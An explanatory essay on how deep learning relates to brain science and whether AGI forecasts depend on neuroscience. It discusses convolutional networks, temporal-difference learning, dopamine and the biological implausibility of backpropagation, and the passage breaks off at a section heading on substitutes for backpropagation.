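# Deep Learning, Brain Science and Forecasts of Artificial General Intelligence

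## The question and the ideas it depends on

Deep learning builds artificial intelligence by training a network of many layers of simple units, adjusting numerical weights to reduce a measured error. The units are based on a 1940s model of the nerve cell, and engineers still call the networks neural. However, most of the recent gains came from optimisation, computing power and data. If AI no longer draws on brain science, a slowdown in brain science might not affect when anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks.

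That inference combines several questions that have different answers. AI's earliest ideas came from attempts to describe the nervous system, but most of the ideas behind its recent progress did not. AI systems resemble brains in some of what they compute, especially in vision, but much less in how they learn and run. Nothing so far shows that further progress requires new brain research, although some neuroscientists and AI researchers expect that it will. A slowdown in neuroscience would therefore probably have little effect on when any AGI built with deep learning arrives. It would slow attempts to copy a brain into a computer, making the first AGI more likely to be unlike a brain.

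### The artificial neuron

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. One common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron has inputs 1, 0.5 and 2, weights 0.8, −0.4 and 0.1, and a bias of −0.5. The products are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.2, so the total with the bias is 0.3, and the neuron outputs 0.3. If the first input drops to 0.2, the total falls to −0.34 and the neuron outputs 0. Without the nonlinear function, several layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six.

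Training sets the weights. Suppose the right output in the first case was 1. The unit missed by 0.7, so the squared error is 0.49. Raising the first weight by 0.1 would lift the output to 0.4 and cut the error to 0.36. Because the third input is larger, raising the third weight by 0.1 instead would lift the output further, to 0.5, and cut the error to 0.25. A training program calculates how every weight in the network affects the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to further examples. Backpropagation, which a later section explains, calculates all of these effects in one backward pass through the network.

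In *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) describe how researchers choose a network's architecture, its learning rule and the error to reduce. The computation then emerges during training, without anyone writing it by hand. People can therefore build a network that recognises faces without knowing how the network, or a brain, does so.

A biological neuron is much more complex than an artificial unit. It receives signals at many contacts, called synapses, and sends a brief impulse down its fibre when its voltage crosses a threshold. It then cannot fire again for a moment. The timing of impulses matters. Neurons come in many types, and their synapses change strength over fractions of a second as well as over years. The artificial unit sums weighted inputs but leaves out nearly all the rest.

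### A shared origin

The simplification began with people who were trying to explain the nervous system. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) noted that a neuron either fires or does not, and treated each firing as a proposition that is either true or false. They assumed that a fixed number of synapses must be active to make a neuron fire, that one active inhibitory synapse prevents firing, that the only significant delay occurs at the synapse, and that the wiring never changes. Under these assumptions, a neuron with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both to be active, and "or" if it needs only one. They proved that logical formulas can describe the behavior of any net without loops, and that for any formula meeting certain conditions, one can construct a net that behaves as the formula describes.

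McCulloch and Pitts used a heat illusion as their worked example. A cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only for a moment, but feels only cold if it stays there. They wrote this as a rule (the "heat" neuron fires if the warmth receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago) and drew a net that obeys it. The net reproduces the illusion, but this does not show that the skin and spinal cord contain such a net, and McCulloch and Pitts were careful about such inferences. Real neurons become more or less excitable with use, and learning changes them permanently. So that their logic would still apply, McCulloch and Pitts replaced such neurons with fictitious fixed ones that gave the same results, and warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation."

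John von Neumann's 1945 report on the architecture of digital computers cited only one work, the paper by McCulloch and Pitts, as historians writing in Communications of the ACM confirm. Von Neumann knew that brains differed from his machines, but he thought the nervous system was, at first glance, digital.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, argued that the logical approach was wrong as an account of brains because it required exact wiring, whereas the connections of a real nervous system are largely random at birth and differ from one animal to the next. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) proposed a network that could start from random wiring and learn. Sensory units on an artificial retina send excitatory or inhibitory signals to "association" units. An association unit fires if the sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and it drives "response"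 units that represent the network's answer. Each association unit also has a value, the strength of its output, which rises with activity, so a stimulus that has once produced a response tends to produce it again. In one version, active cells gain value at the expense of inactive ones, because Rosenblatt supposed that cells compete for metabolic supplies.

Rosenblatt's perceptron already had the main parts of a modern network, which are weighted inputs, a threshold, and learning by changing the strengths of connections. He still meant it as a theory of the brain, but he deliberately left out the special and often unknown conditions of particular organisms. So from the start, the field took principles from neuroscience without the biological detail.

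### Three things "understanding the brain" can mean

How much people need to know about the brain to build AGI depends on the kind of knowledge. The usual classification comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. His book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels at which an information-processing device needs explaining, and illustrates them with a supermarket cash register.

The top level is the problem the device solves and why it is the right problem. Shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods doesn't change the total, and that returning an item cancels its price. Those conditions define addition, so a cash register adds. The middle level is the algorithm and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The register might hold prices as decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry. The bottom level is the physical implementation, such as gears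 or transistors. A child who adds on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register with entirely different hardware.

Marr described the levels as only loosely coupled. Hardware favours some algorithms over others. A brain has something like ten thousand connections for every cell, which suits algorithms that do many things at once, whereas the conventional computers of Marr's day had about as many connections as switching elements and often did better working step by step. But understanding one level does not amount to understanding another. Marr wrote that studying only neurons to understand perception is like studying only feathers to understand flight, because we need aerodynamics to make sense of the feathers.

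A person who says that AGI must wait until scientists understand the brain might mean any of three things. Engineers might need to learn which problems the brain solves, such as what a child is doing when she learns a new word after hearing it once. They might need to learn how the brain solves those problems. Or they might need the physical details of its cells and wiring, as a project to copy a particular brain would. Slow progress on the wiring would make that last project fail, but it might not matter to someone who only wanted a clear statement of the problem.

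Deep learning complicates Marr's levels of understanding in a way he did not foresee. Tomaso Poggio, who had worked out the levels with him, returned to them thirty years later in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012). He placed learning above Marr's top level and evolution above learning. He reasoned that someone who knows how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can reproduce the ability without understanding the algorithm the machine ends up using. Deep learning networks later became a clear engineering example of this, though in the same paper he called them "likely to be just a distraction" for anyone trying to understand how brains learn.

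### Origin, mechanism and dependence

People who say AI has "diverged" from neuroscience may be making any of the following claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

- **Divergence of origin:** new AI methods no longer come from findings about the brain.
- **Divergence of mechanism:** AI systems compute or learn in ways that brains do not.
- **Dependence:** nobody can reach AGI without further understanding of the brain.

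A technology can draw on ideas about the brain without working like a brain. For example, one of the digital computer's founding documents drew on a model of neurons, but a laptop does not work the way a brain does.

Neither kind of divergence settles whether dependence is true. A pocket calculator uses methods from arithmetic and runs them on circuits quite unlike nerve tissue, and its makers never needed neuroscience to improve it. Both divergences hold, and dependence is false. An AI system could likewise take nothing from biology in its design, be unlike it in its workings, and match people at everything except forming lasting memories of new events. If the only remedy that could work required a discovery about how the brain stores memories, both divergences would still hold, but dependence would be true. The two cases differ only in what the remaining obstacles require, so we cannot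 distinguish them by tracing where AI's ideas came from.

The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano argues that AI has moved away from brain science, will continue to do so, and does not depend on it to create intelligence. His essay *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, published by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, credits brain research with several of AI's older ideas, especially that a network stores information in the strengths of its connections. He then argues that the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, broke with that tradition. For instance, it tracks the order of words by attaching a position to each one, whereas a brain tracks time through the continuing activity of its circuits. He expects the two fields to keep separating, much as computer science left neuroscience behind after von Neumann. Poggio had predicted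 the opposite in 2012, that neuroscience would soon supply AI with new ideas. The transformer supports Buonomano's view over Poggio's, but Buonomano's claim that AI does not depend on neuroscience rests on an analogy. He infers that the brain is not the only way to create intelligence because it was not the only way to process information. The analogy makes an independent route to intelligence possible, but it does not show that engineers are on one.

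### What would count as AGI

Whether engineers are on a route to AGI also depends on how AGI is defined, and definitions conflict. OpenAI's charter defines it by its effect on work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten equally weighted domains, taken from research on human intelligence tests, and scores systems from 0 to 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, instead measures how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks.

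The same machine can count as AGI under one of these standards and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tests the claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under the psychological standard or Chollet's. Under the economic standard, it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the exact verdicts deserve less weight than the fact that they differed. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human yardstick because, it argues, human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

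The dispute now extends beyond researchers. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there." Neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

The definitions of AGI from OpenAI, Hendrycks and Chollet differ, but all of them concern what a system can do or learn to do, and none requires it to work like a brain. A system that works differently from a brain can therefore still count as AGI, unless that difference leaves it unable to do something the definition requires.

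### The argument to test

The case for thinking that AGI need not wait for neuroscience has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Deep learning advances by mathematical and engineering methods, without new findings about the brain.
2. Deep learning is advancing toward general intelligence.
3. Therefore, slow neuroscience need not delay AGI.

The premises describe only the progress made so far, so they don't establish a conclusion about the progress still needed. A critic can accept both premises and still hold that engineering will take AI far and then stall at some ability that only the brain can show us how to build. The conclusion follows only if we also assume that the methods which brought AI this far will overcome what remains. That assumption amounts to denying that AI depends on brain science, which is the point in dispute, so neither side can take it for granted. The critic also needs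 more than evidence that deep learning has stalled, because another engineering method might succeed where it failed, and the stall would not by itself show that the answer lay in the brain.

The claim that deep learning advances without brain research can be tested against three groups of technical ideas. The first is convolutional networks and reward learning, where engineers borrowed from biology. The second is backpropagation, which the brain is not known to use. The third is transformers and the scaling that followed them. Comparing networks with brain recordings tests whether their mechanisms diverge from the brain's. This matters because, if better models kept becoming more brain-like, researchers might be able to use neuroscience to predict where engineering would go next. ARC-AGI and similar tests provide evidence on whether deep learning is approaching general intelligence at all.

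Supporters of the NeuroAI research programme challenge the unstated assumption directly by naming abilities that they think engineering will not reach without help from biology. The conclusion also matters for forecasts. In their 2011 dispute, Paul Allen and Ray Kurzweil tied the date of advanced AI to progress in understanding the brain, while the later "biological anchors" method uses the brain for little more than an estimate of how much computing AGI might need. Brain emulation is the exception to the conclusion, because copying a brain requires first learning in detail what is in it.

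## Convolutional networks and reward learning: what engineers took from brain research

The best examples of brain research contributing to AI are convolutional networks, which recognise images, and temporal-difference learning, which trains a system through reward. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), a review from the AI company DeepMind, traced both to neuroscience. Gershman (2024) re-examined both histories in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* and concluded that the brain inspired engineers only loosely, and that most ideas went from AI to neuroscience.

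The details mostly favour Gershman. Recordings of the visual cortex gave engineers the idea of stacking small detectors in layers, but the step that made such networks practical to train conflicts with what physiologists found there. Engineers also had a working reward-learning algorithm years before anyone matched it to a signal in the brain.

### Recordings from the cat's visual cortex

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel pushed fine tungsten electrodes into the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats, showed the animals spots and bars of light, and recorded from single cells. Their 1959 paper, *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, described 45 cells, each of which they had watched for two to nine hours. A cell reacted to light only within a small region of the retina, its receptive field. Light in some parts of the field made the cell fire more, light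 in other parts suppressed it, and a large spot covering both usually had no effect. Because these parts tended to lie side by side in strips, the angle of the stimulus mattered. One cell fired strongly in response to a narrow vertical slit of light and did not respond when the slit was horizontal.

Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, classified 233 of 303 cells as simple and the other 70 as complex. For simple cells, a map of which parts of the receptive field excited the cell and which suppressed it roughly predicted the response to any shape. One complex cell needed a thin horizontal slit but responded to it almost anywhere in its field. A cell would behave like this if it took its input from several simple cells that responded best to the same angle at neighbouring positions. Hubel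 and Wiesel proposed such a hierarchy, in which later cells respond to more complicated features and depend less on exact position.

### From the neocognitron to weight sharing

Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked at a laboratory of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the hierarchy into a computer model. He wanted a system that could recognise a pattern wherever it appeared, and he hoped that building one would give a clue to how the brain does it. The model in Fukushima (1980), *Neocognitron*, alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells, which correspond to simple and complex cells. Each S-cell responds to one feature in a small area. Each C-cell takes input from a group of S-cells that respond to the same feature at neighbouring positions. A C-cell responds strongly if any one of its S-cells does, so it stays active when the pattern shifts a little. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer until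 each cell in the last layer covers the whole image. After many presentations of a set of unlabelled patterns, each pattern activated a single cell in the last layer, wherever the pattern appeared.

To get this result, Fukushima grouped the S-cells into planes and assumed that all the cells in a plane have the same input connections, shifted to a different position for each cell. Engineers now call this weight sharing.

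Convolution reduces the number of weights a network needs. Suppose an image of 32 by 32 pixels feeds a layer of 28 by 28 units, with one unit for each position that a window of five by five pixels can take in the image.

- If every unit connects to every pixel, the layer needs 1,024 × 784 = 802,816 weights.
- If each unit sees only its own 5 by 5 patch, the layer needs 784 × 25 = 19,600.
- If all the units also use the same weights, the layer needs 25.

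The shared set of 25 weights is a filter, and applying it at every position is a convolution. A filter with positive weights down its middle column and negative weights on either side gives a high output wherever the image contains a bright vertical line. The layer's output is a map of where such lines are. Real layers use many filters, each with its own map, but a hundred filters of this size need only 2,500 weights. Restricting each unit to a small patch, as in the cortex, cuts the number of weights about 41-fold, and sharing the weights cuts it by a further factor of 784. A network with fewer weights needs fewer training examples, and every image trains the filter at 784 positions at once.

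Fukushima's network learned by strengthening the connections of its most active cells. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) at AT&T Bell Laboratories kept the general layout but trained the whole network with backpropagation to read digits from American zip codes. In its first layer, the 576 units of each map share 26 weights (25 for the image patch each unit reads and one bias). The full network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights. After about three days of training on 9,840 digits, it misread 3.4% of the digits in the test set.

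Le Cun and colleagues noted that their layers resembled the neocognitron, but they justified the design on engineering grounds. A detector that is useful in one part of an image will probably be useful in others, and a network with fewer free weights is more likely to classify new digits correctly. For weight sharing they cited earlier work on training networks, not physiology. Another paper from the group, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), describes these design choices as "constraints from the task domain".

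Convolutional networks took over computer vision after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered one called AlexNet in an annual contest to label photographs. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, and they trained it on 1.2 million images for five or six days with two graphics processors. The right label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet had some new engineering features, such as a simpler nonlinear function, but the 1989 network already used local filters, shared weights and backpropagation. The biggest changes were a much larger network, more data and faster hardware.

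### Where weight sharing departs from the cortex

Cells in the cortex are not shifted copies of one another. The receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel measured in 1959 ranged from about 4 to 10 degrees of visual angle. Some had matching strips on either side of the centre, some were lopsided, and some had only two regions. In their 1962 study, Hubel and Wiesel sorted the 116 simple cells whose fields they had mapped in detail into six types, and the most common type had only 28 members. They also reported that they kept finding new varieties.

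Gershman argues that this variation directly contradicts weight sharing, but the 1959 and 1962 data seem too limited to support this. A convolutional layer also contains many different filters, and recordings from a few hundred cells cannot show whether the cortex repeats each variety at every position. His stronger evidence is Hubel and Wiesel's 1974 report that receptive fields in monkeys get larger with distance from the centre of gaze. A convolutional layer applies every filter at the same size across the whole image, so adding more filters would not reproduce this.

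The way the neocognitron learns is a further difficulty. The program picks the most active S-cell in a plane, strengthens its connections, and makes the same changes to every other cell in the plane. A brain would need some way to copy changes from one cell's synapses to those of many distant cells. Fukushima assumed that synapses change together in this way because his model needed it, but he acknowledged that nobody knew whether real synapses do, or how they could.

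Convolutional networks therefore combine one idea borrowed from the brain with another that conflicts with how the brain works. Gershman points out that the biologically implausible idea was very useful in practice because it sharply reduced the number of weights to learn.

### How much of this structure vision transformers kept

Later designs show which of these ideas were necessary. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the transformer from language processing and applied it to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each into a list of numbers. From the first layer on, every patch can exchange information with every other, however far apart they are. The network has to learn from scratch which patches are neighbours.

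With 1.3 million training images, the vision transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, whose built-in structure made up for the shortage of examples. With about 300 million, it scored higher than they did. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' best version reached 88.55% on ImageNet, the standard photograph test, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same data, and it used about a quarter of the computing time.

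*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) separated the structure of convolutional networks into three parts: a hierarchy of scales, locality (the assumption that nearby pixels belong together) and weight sharing. Vision transformers had already dropped the hierarchy. Nguyen and colleagues also removed locality by treating every pixel as a separate item. On a test with small images in 100 categories, this version scored 86.4%, while a model of the same size with 2 by 2 patches scored 83.7%. The pixel version needed far more computation to run, and it still applied the same weights at every position. When Nguyen and colleagues tried to remove both locality and weight sharing, they concluded that this was not yet feasible.

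Engineers could drop local fields and hierarchy, the two features most plausibly taken from the visual cortex, but they kept the feature that conflicts with how the cortex works.

Networks with local filters can still match transformers when they have enough training data. In Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, convolutional networks pretrained on a very large set of labelled images matched the reported results of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation, and the best reached 90.4% on ImageNet. Transformers can also learn locality. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) reports that a small vision transformer learned to attend to nearby patches when its training images included composites made by pasting a piece of one picture into another.

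The same question now arises for chatbots that accept images. Most of them contain a vision encoder, a separate network (usually a vision transformer) that processes the picture before the language model receives it. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared models with and without one. Those without an encoder did worse at every scale tested, but the gap shrank as the amount of computation grew. If the fitted curves hold, the gap will close at around 10²² arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of what a recent flagship model used. The early layers of the encoder-free models had begun to perform the encoder's function.

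Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, are less optimistic about encoder-free models. They trained models using up to 2.9 × 10²² operations, past the predicted crossing point, and the encoder-free ones still did worse on questions about images, even with extra weights to make up for the missing encoder. Reserving some weights for vision did help, and it worked about as well inside the language model's first layers as in a separate encoder. Chen and colleagues measured how well models predicted text, not how well they answered visual questions, so the two results do not strictly conflict. *Tuna-2* (2026), from a third group, reports state-of-the-art results without any encoder. Vision may well need some capacity of its own, but researchers are now testing this by training the alternatives and comparing their scores.

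### Temporal-difference learning

The second example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards without being given the right answers. It acts, sometimes receives a reward, and has to work out which earlier situations and actions led to the reward. The reward may come long afterwards, as when a player wins a board game after fifty moves.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning handles the delay by comparing each prediction with the next one. The system keeps a value V for every situation, which is its estimate of the reward still to come. Each time it moves from one situation to the next, it calculates an error:

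δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here r is the reward received on the way, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If things turn out better than predicted, δ is positive and the system raises V(current) by a fraction of δ. If they turn out worse, it lowers V(current). The system can make these updates before the final outcome is known, because the next prediction already reflects new information about it.

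Suppose a cue appears at unpredictable times and, after a pause, an animal gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9, let every value start at 0, and let each update correct half of the error. Nothing predicts the cue, so the value of the time before it stays at 0.

| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the pause begins | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
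| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise, and the pause gains a value of 0.5. On the second trial the cue leads to a pause that already has some value, so the cue gains value too. Over the following trials the error moves back from the juice to the cue, the earliest event that predicts the juice. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is negative at the moment the juice was due.

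Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who did much of the work on TD learning, were also trying to explain how animals learn. Hassabis and colleagues describe its development as "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning. They single out second-order conditioning, in which an animal first learns that a tone predicts food, then comes to respond to a light that has predicted only the tone. TD learning explains this easily because the learned value of the tone acts as a reward.

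Gershman tests that history by comparing two of Sutton and Barto's publications on conditioning, one from 1981, before they had TD learning, and one from 1990, after they had it. Both drew on largely the same experiments. If those experiments had been enough to suggest the algorithm, he argues, Sutton and Barto would probably have found it in 1981. In the years between, researchers worked out what problem a reward learner has to solve, and this led to the better account of animal conditioning.

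This argument about where the algorithm came from is persuasive, but it leaves room for the experiments to have played a role. Hassabis and colleagues cite the 1981 paper for second-order conditioning, so Sutton and Barto had years to think about a result that a good algorithm ought to explain. The disagreement is also partly about what "neuroscience" means. The DeepMind review counts psychology as part of neuroscience, and conditioning experiments measure what animals do without examining their brains. If neuroscience means findings about the brain itself, it contributed very little to TD learning, as Gershman says.

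### Dopamine and the prediction error

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, while monkeys learned that a signal predicted fruit juice. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After training they fired in response to the signal and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the time the juice was due. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the TD error behaves the same way, as the first row and the last two rows of the table show, and proposed that dopamine neurons broadcast this error to the rest of the brain.

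A more recent refinement of TD learning also began in engineering. Ordinary TD learning estimates the average reward, but in 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos, then at DeepMind, showed that game-playing systems did better when they learned the whole range of possible rewards. One way to do this is to use many predictors that react differently to good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 1 or 9. A predictor that responds equally to both kinds of surprise settles at 5, the average. One that responds three times as strongly to good surprises settles at 7, and one that responds three times as strongly to bad surprises settles at 3. Together, the three values reflect the spread of rewards as well as the average.

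In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in recordings from mice that received rewards of unpredictable size. If all dopamine neurons shared one prediction, they would all switch from a decrease in firing to an increase at the same reward size. Instead, a medium reward made some cells fire more and others fire less. The cells that switched at larger rewards also responded more strongly to rewards that were better than predicted, as the algorithm predicts.

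Some neuroscientists now doubt that dopamine carries a TD error. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong and colleagues gave mice drops of sugar water at random times. The dopamine response grew as the mice got used to this, which a TD error should not do. They proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what might have caused it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023), Coddington and colleagues argued that dopamine sets how fast mice learn rather than providing the error they learn from.

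Defenders of the TD account have replied with new experiments. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Gershman and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the original cue weakened when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a different cue preceded them. A TD model that tracks the time between trials reproduces both results, but Jeong and colleagues' model does not. The question is still open. The answer won't change how well TD learning works in machines, because its usefulness there never depended on dopamine. Coddington and colleagues based their rival theory on engineering methods that train artificial agents to act directly, without first learning values.

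### Inspiration or confirmation

Gershman argues that ideas tend to flow from engineering to neuroscience because scientists cannot find the principles behind recordings of neurons without knowing what kind of structure to look for, and that knowledge usually comes from outside neuroscience. For example, engineers and mathematicians developed information theory and Fourier analysis before neuroscientists used them to explain sensory cells. Gershman accepts that engineers only ever wanted loose inspiration and that nobody proposes to copy every detail of a brain. But he thinks this makes "inspiration" almost empty, because engineers still need a theory to decide which details to copy.

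He overstates this a little. Fukushima needed a theory to build the neocognitron, but he also needed Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy, which nobody had derived from mathematics. Engineers might have arrived at local, layered detectors without it. Le Cun and colleagues could justify such detectors without mentioning the brain, although the neocognitron had been around for nine years by then.

Hassabis and colleagues argue that few of the vast number of possible ways to build a thinking machine are likely to work, and that the brain is the only proof so far that any does. Studying it can therefore suggest new algorithms and help engineers judge existing ones. Their best example of the first benefit is DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. DQN stores moments of past play and later trains on them in mixed order, so that it does not learn from a long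 run of nearly identical frames. According to Hassabis and colleagues, theories about how the hippocampus and cortex share the work of memory directly inspired this "experience replay". Hassabis helped build DQN, so he is a good witness to what its makers had in mind. But Long-Ji Lin had already used experience replay in reinforcement learning by 1992, three years before the earlier of the two papers that the review cites for the theory. Neuroscience may therefore have encouraged DeepMind to adopt a technique that had originated elsewhere.

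The two sides nearly agree on the second benefit. Gershman proposes that AI researchers look for convergence instead of inspiration. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, the algorithm is probably on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. He calls this a weaker rule, since the brain may lack some good algorithms and use some that are not good. It helps most when the usual tests cannot show which candidate algorithm is better. Hassabis and colleagues would rely on it more. If an algorithm performs poorly but turns out to be central to how the brain works, they expect further engineering effort to be worthwhile.

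The confirmation of TD learning came too late to make much difference, because Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program had already used the method to reach expert level by 1995, two years before the dopamine paper. Convolutional networks are a better case for the rule. Most computer vision researchers preferred other methods for more than twenty years after the zip code results, but anyone who knew that the cortex uses layers of local detectors had a reason to keep working on convolutional networks. But the rule can only help engineers choose between algorithms they already have.

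Gershman thinks biology is unnecessary for progress in AI but can guide work toward particular goals, such as using less energy. When Harvard set up the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence together, he suggested to its directors that if they really wanted AI inspired by biology, they should limit the institute's computers to the power of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs. The directors did not adopt the idea.

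## Backpropagation: a learning rule the brain is not known to use

The convolutional networks and Atari-playing systems of the last section learn by backpropagation, which owes little to brain research. Mathematicians and control engineers had worked out versions of it by the early 1970s as an efficient way to calculate derivatives. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), but conceded there that the procedure, as it stood, was not a plausible model of learning in brains. Forty years later, nobody has shown that any brain uses it, though some neuroscientists still suspect that brains approximate it. Researchers also haven't found a clearly brain-like rule that trains large networks as well as backpropagation does.

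### One weight update, step by step

A simple example is a network with one input x, one hidden unit h, one output y and, for simplicity, no biases. Weight w connects the input to the hidden unit, and weight v connects the hidden unit to the output. The hidden unit computes h = f(wx), where f is the nonlinear function that turns negative totals into zero. The output is y = vh. If the right answer is t, the squared error is E = (y − t)².

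Training requires the rate at which E changes as each weight changes, written ∂E/∂v and ∂E/∂w. The weight v affects E only through y. The weight w affects h, which affects y, which affects E. The chain rule of calculus gives the total effect by multiplying the effects along the path:

∂E/∂v = 2(y − t) × h

∂E/∂w = 2(y − t) × v × f′(wx) × x

The slope of f, written f′, is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. Both lines begin with 2(y − t), the error signal at the output. Backpropagation calculates this once, then multiplies it by v and f′ to get an error signal for the hidden unit. Let x = 2, w = 0.5, v = 0.6 and t = 1.

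- **Forward pass:** h = 0.5 × 2 = 1, and y = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so E = 0.16.
- **Backward pass:** The output's error signal is 2 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.8, so ∂E/∂v = −0.8 × 1 = −0.8. The hidden unit's error signal is −0.8 × 0.6 × 1 = −0.48, so ∂E/∂w = −0.48 × 2 = −0.96.
- **Update:** Both rates are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, v rises to 0.68 and w to 0.596.

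With the new weights, the output is about 0.81 and the squared error falls from 0.16 to about 0.036.

A deeper network repeats the backward step layer by layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the error signal of every unit it feeds by the connecting weight, then adds up the results. A backward pass finds how every weight affects the error, using roughly twice the computation of one forward pass. Finding this by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take a billion runs per update for a billion weights.

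### What a brain would need to do the same

Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, later turned to neuroscience. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he objected that backpropagation, taken literally, requires information to travel rapidly backward along a neuron's output fibre, from its synapses to the cell body, which he thought highly unlikely. A second set of neurons might carry the errors back instead, but this raises other difficulties.

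The backward pass multiplies the error by v, the same number that the forward pass used. Synapses generally work in one direction, so the returning error would have to cross a different synapse, whose strength would have to match the forward one's and keep matching it as both changed. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, reports no biological evidence for such precise symmetry.

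Timing is another difficulty. A network computes its answer, then stops and sends errors back, and it must keep the values of h and x until the errors arrive. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with neural circuits, which run continuously and have no clearly separate phases for using and updating stored knowledge.

Error signals can also be negative, as the hidden unit's was (−0.48), but a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and most neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them. A circuit could represent negative errors as dips below a resting rate, or use separate groups of cells for positive and negative errors. It would also have to deliver the errors without disturbing the activity the network uses to compute its answer. The rule that each neuron only excites or only inhibits is probably the least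 serious of these obstacles. According to Etter, artificial networks that obey it train as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided that the inhibition centres and rescales the excitation.

Finally, the calculation needs t, the right answer, but primates learn to see mostly from images that nobody has labelled. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) notes that they do so without any known mechanism equivalent to backpropagation through many layers. The lack of labels is a weaker objection than it looks, because a network can use backpropagation to predict part of its own input, such as the next word or a hidden patch of an image, and the input then provides the right answer.

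### Four proposed substitutes

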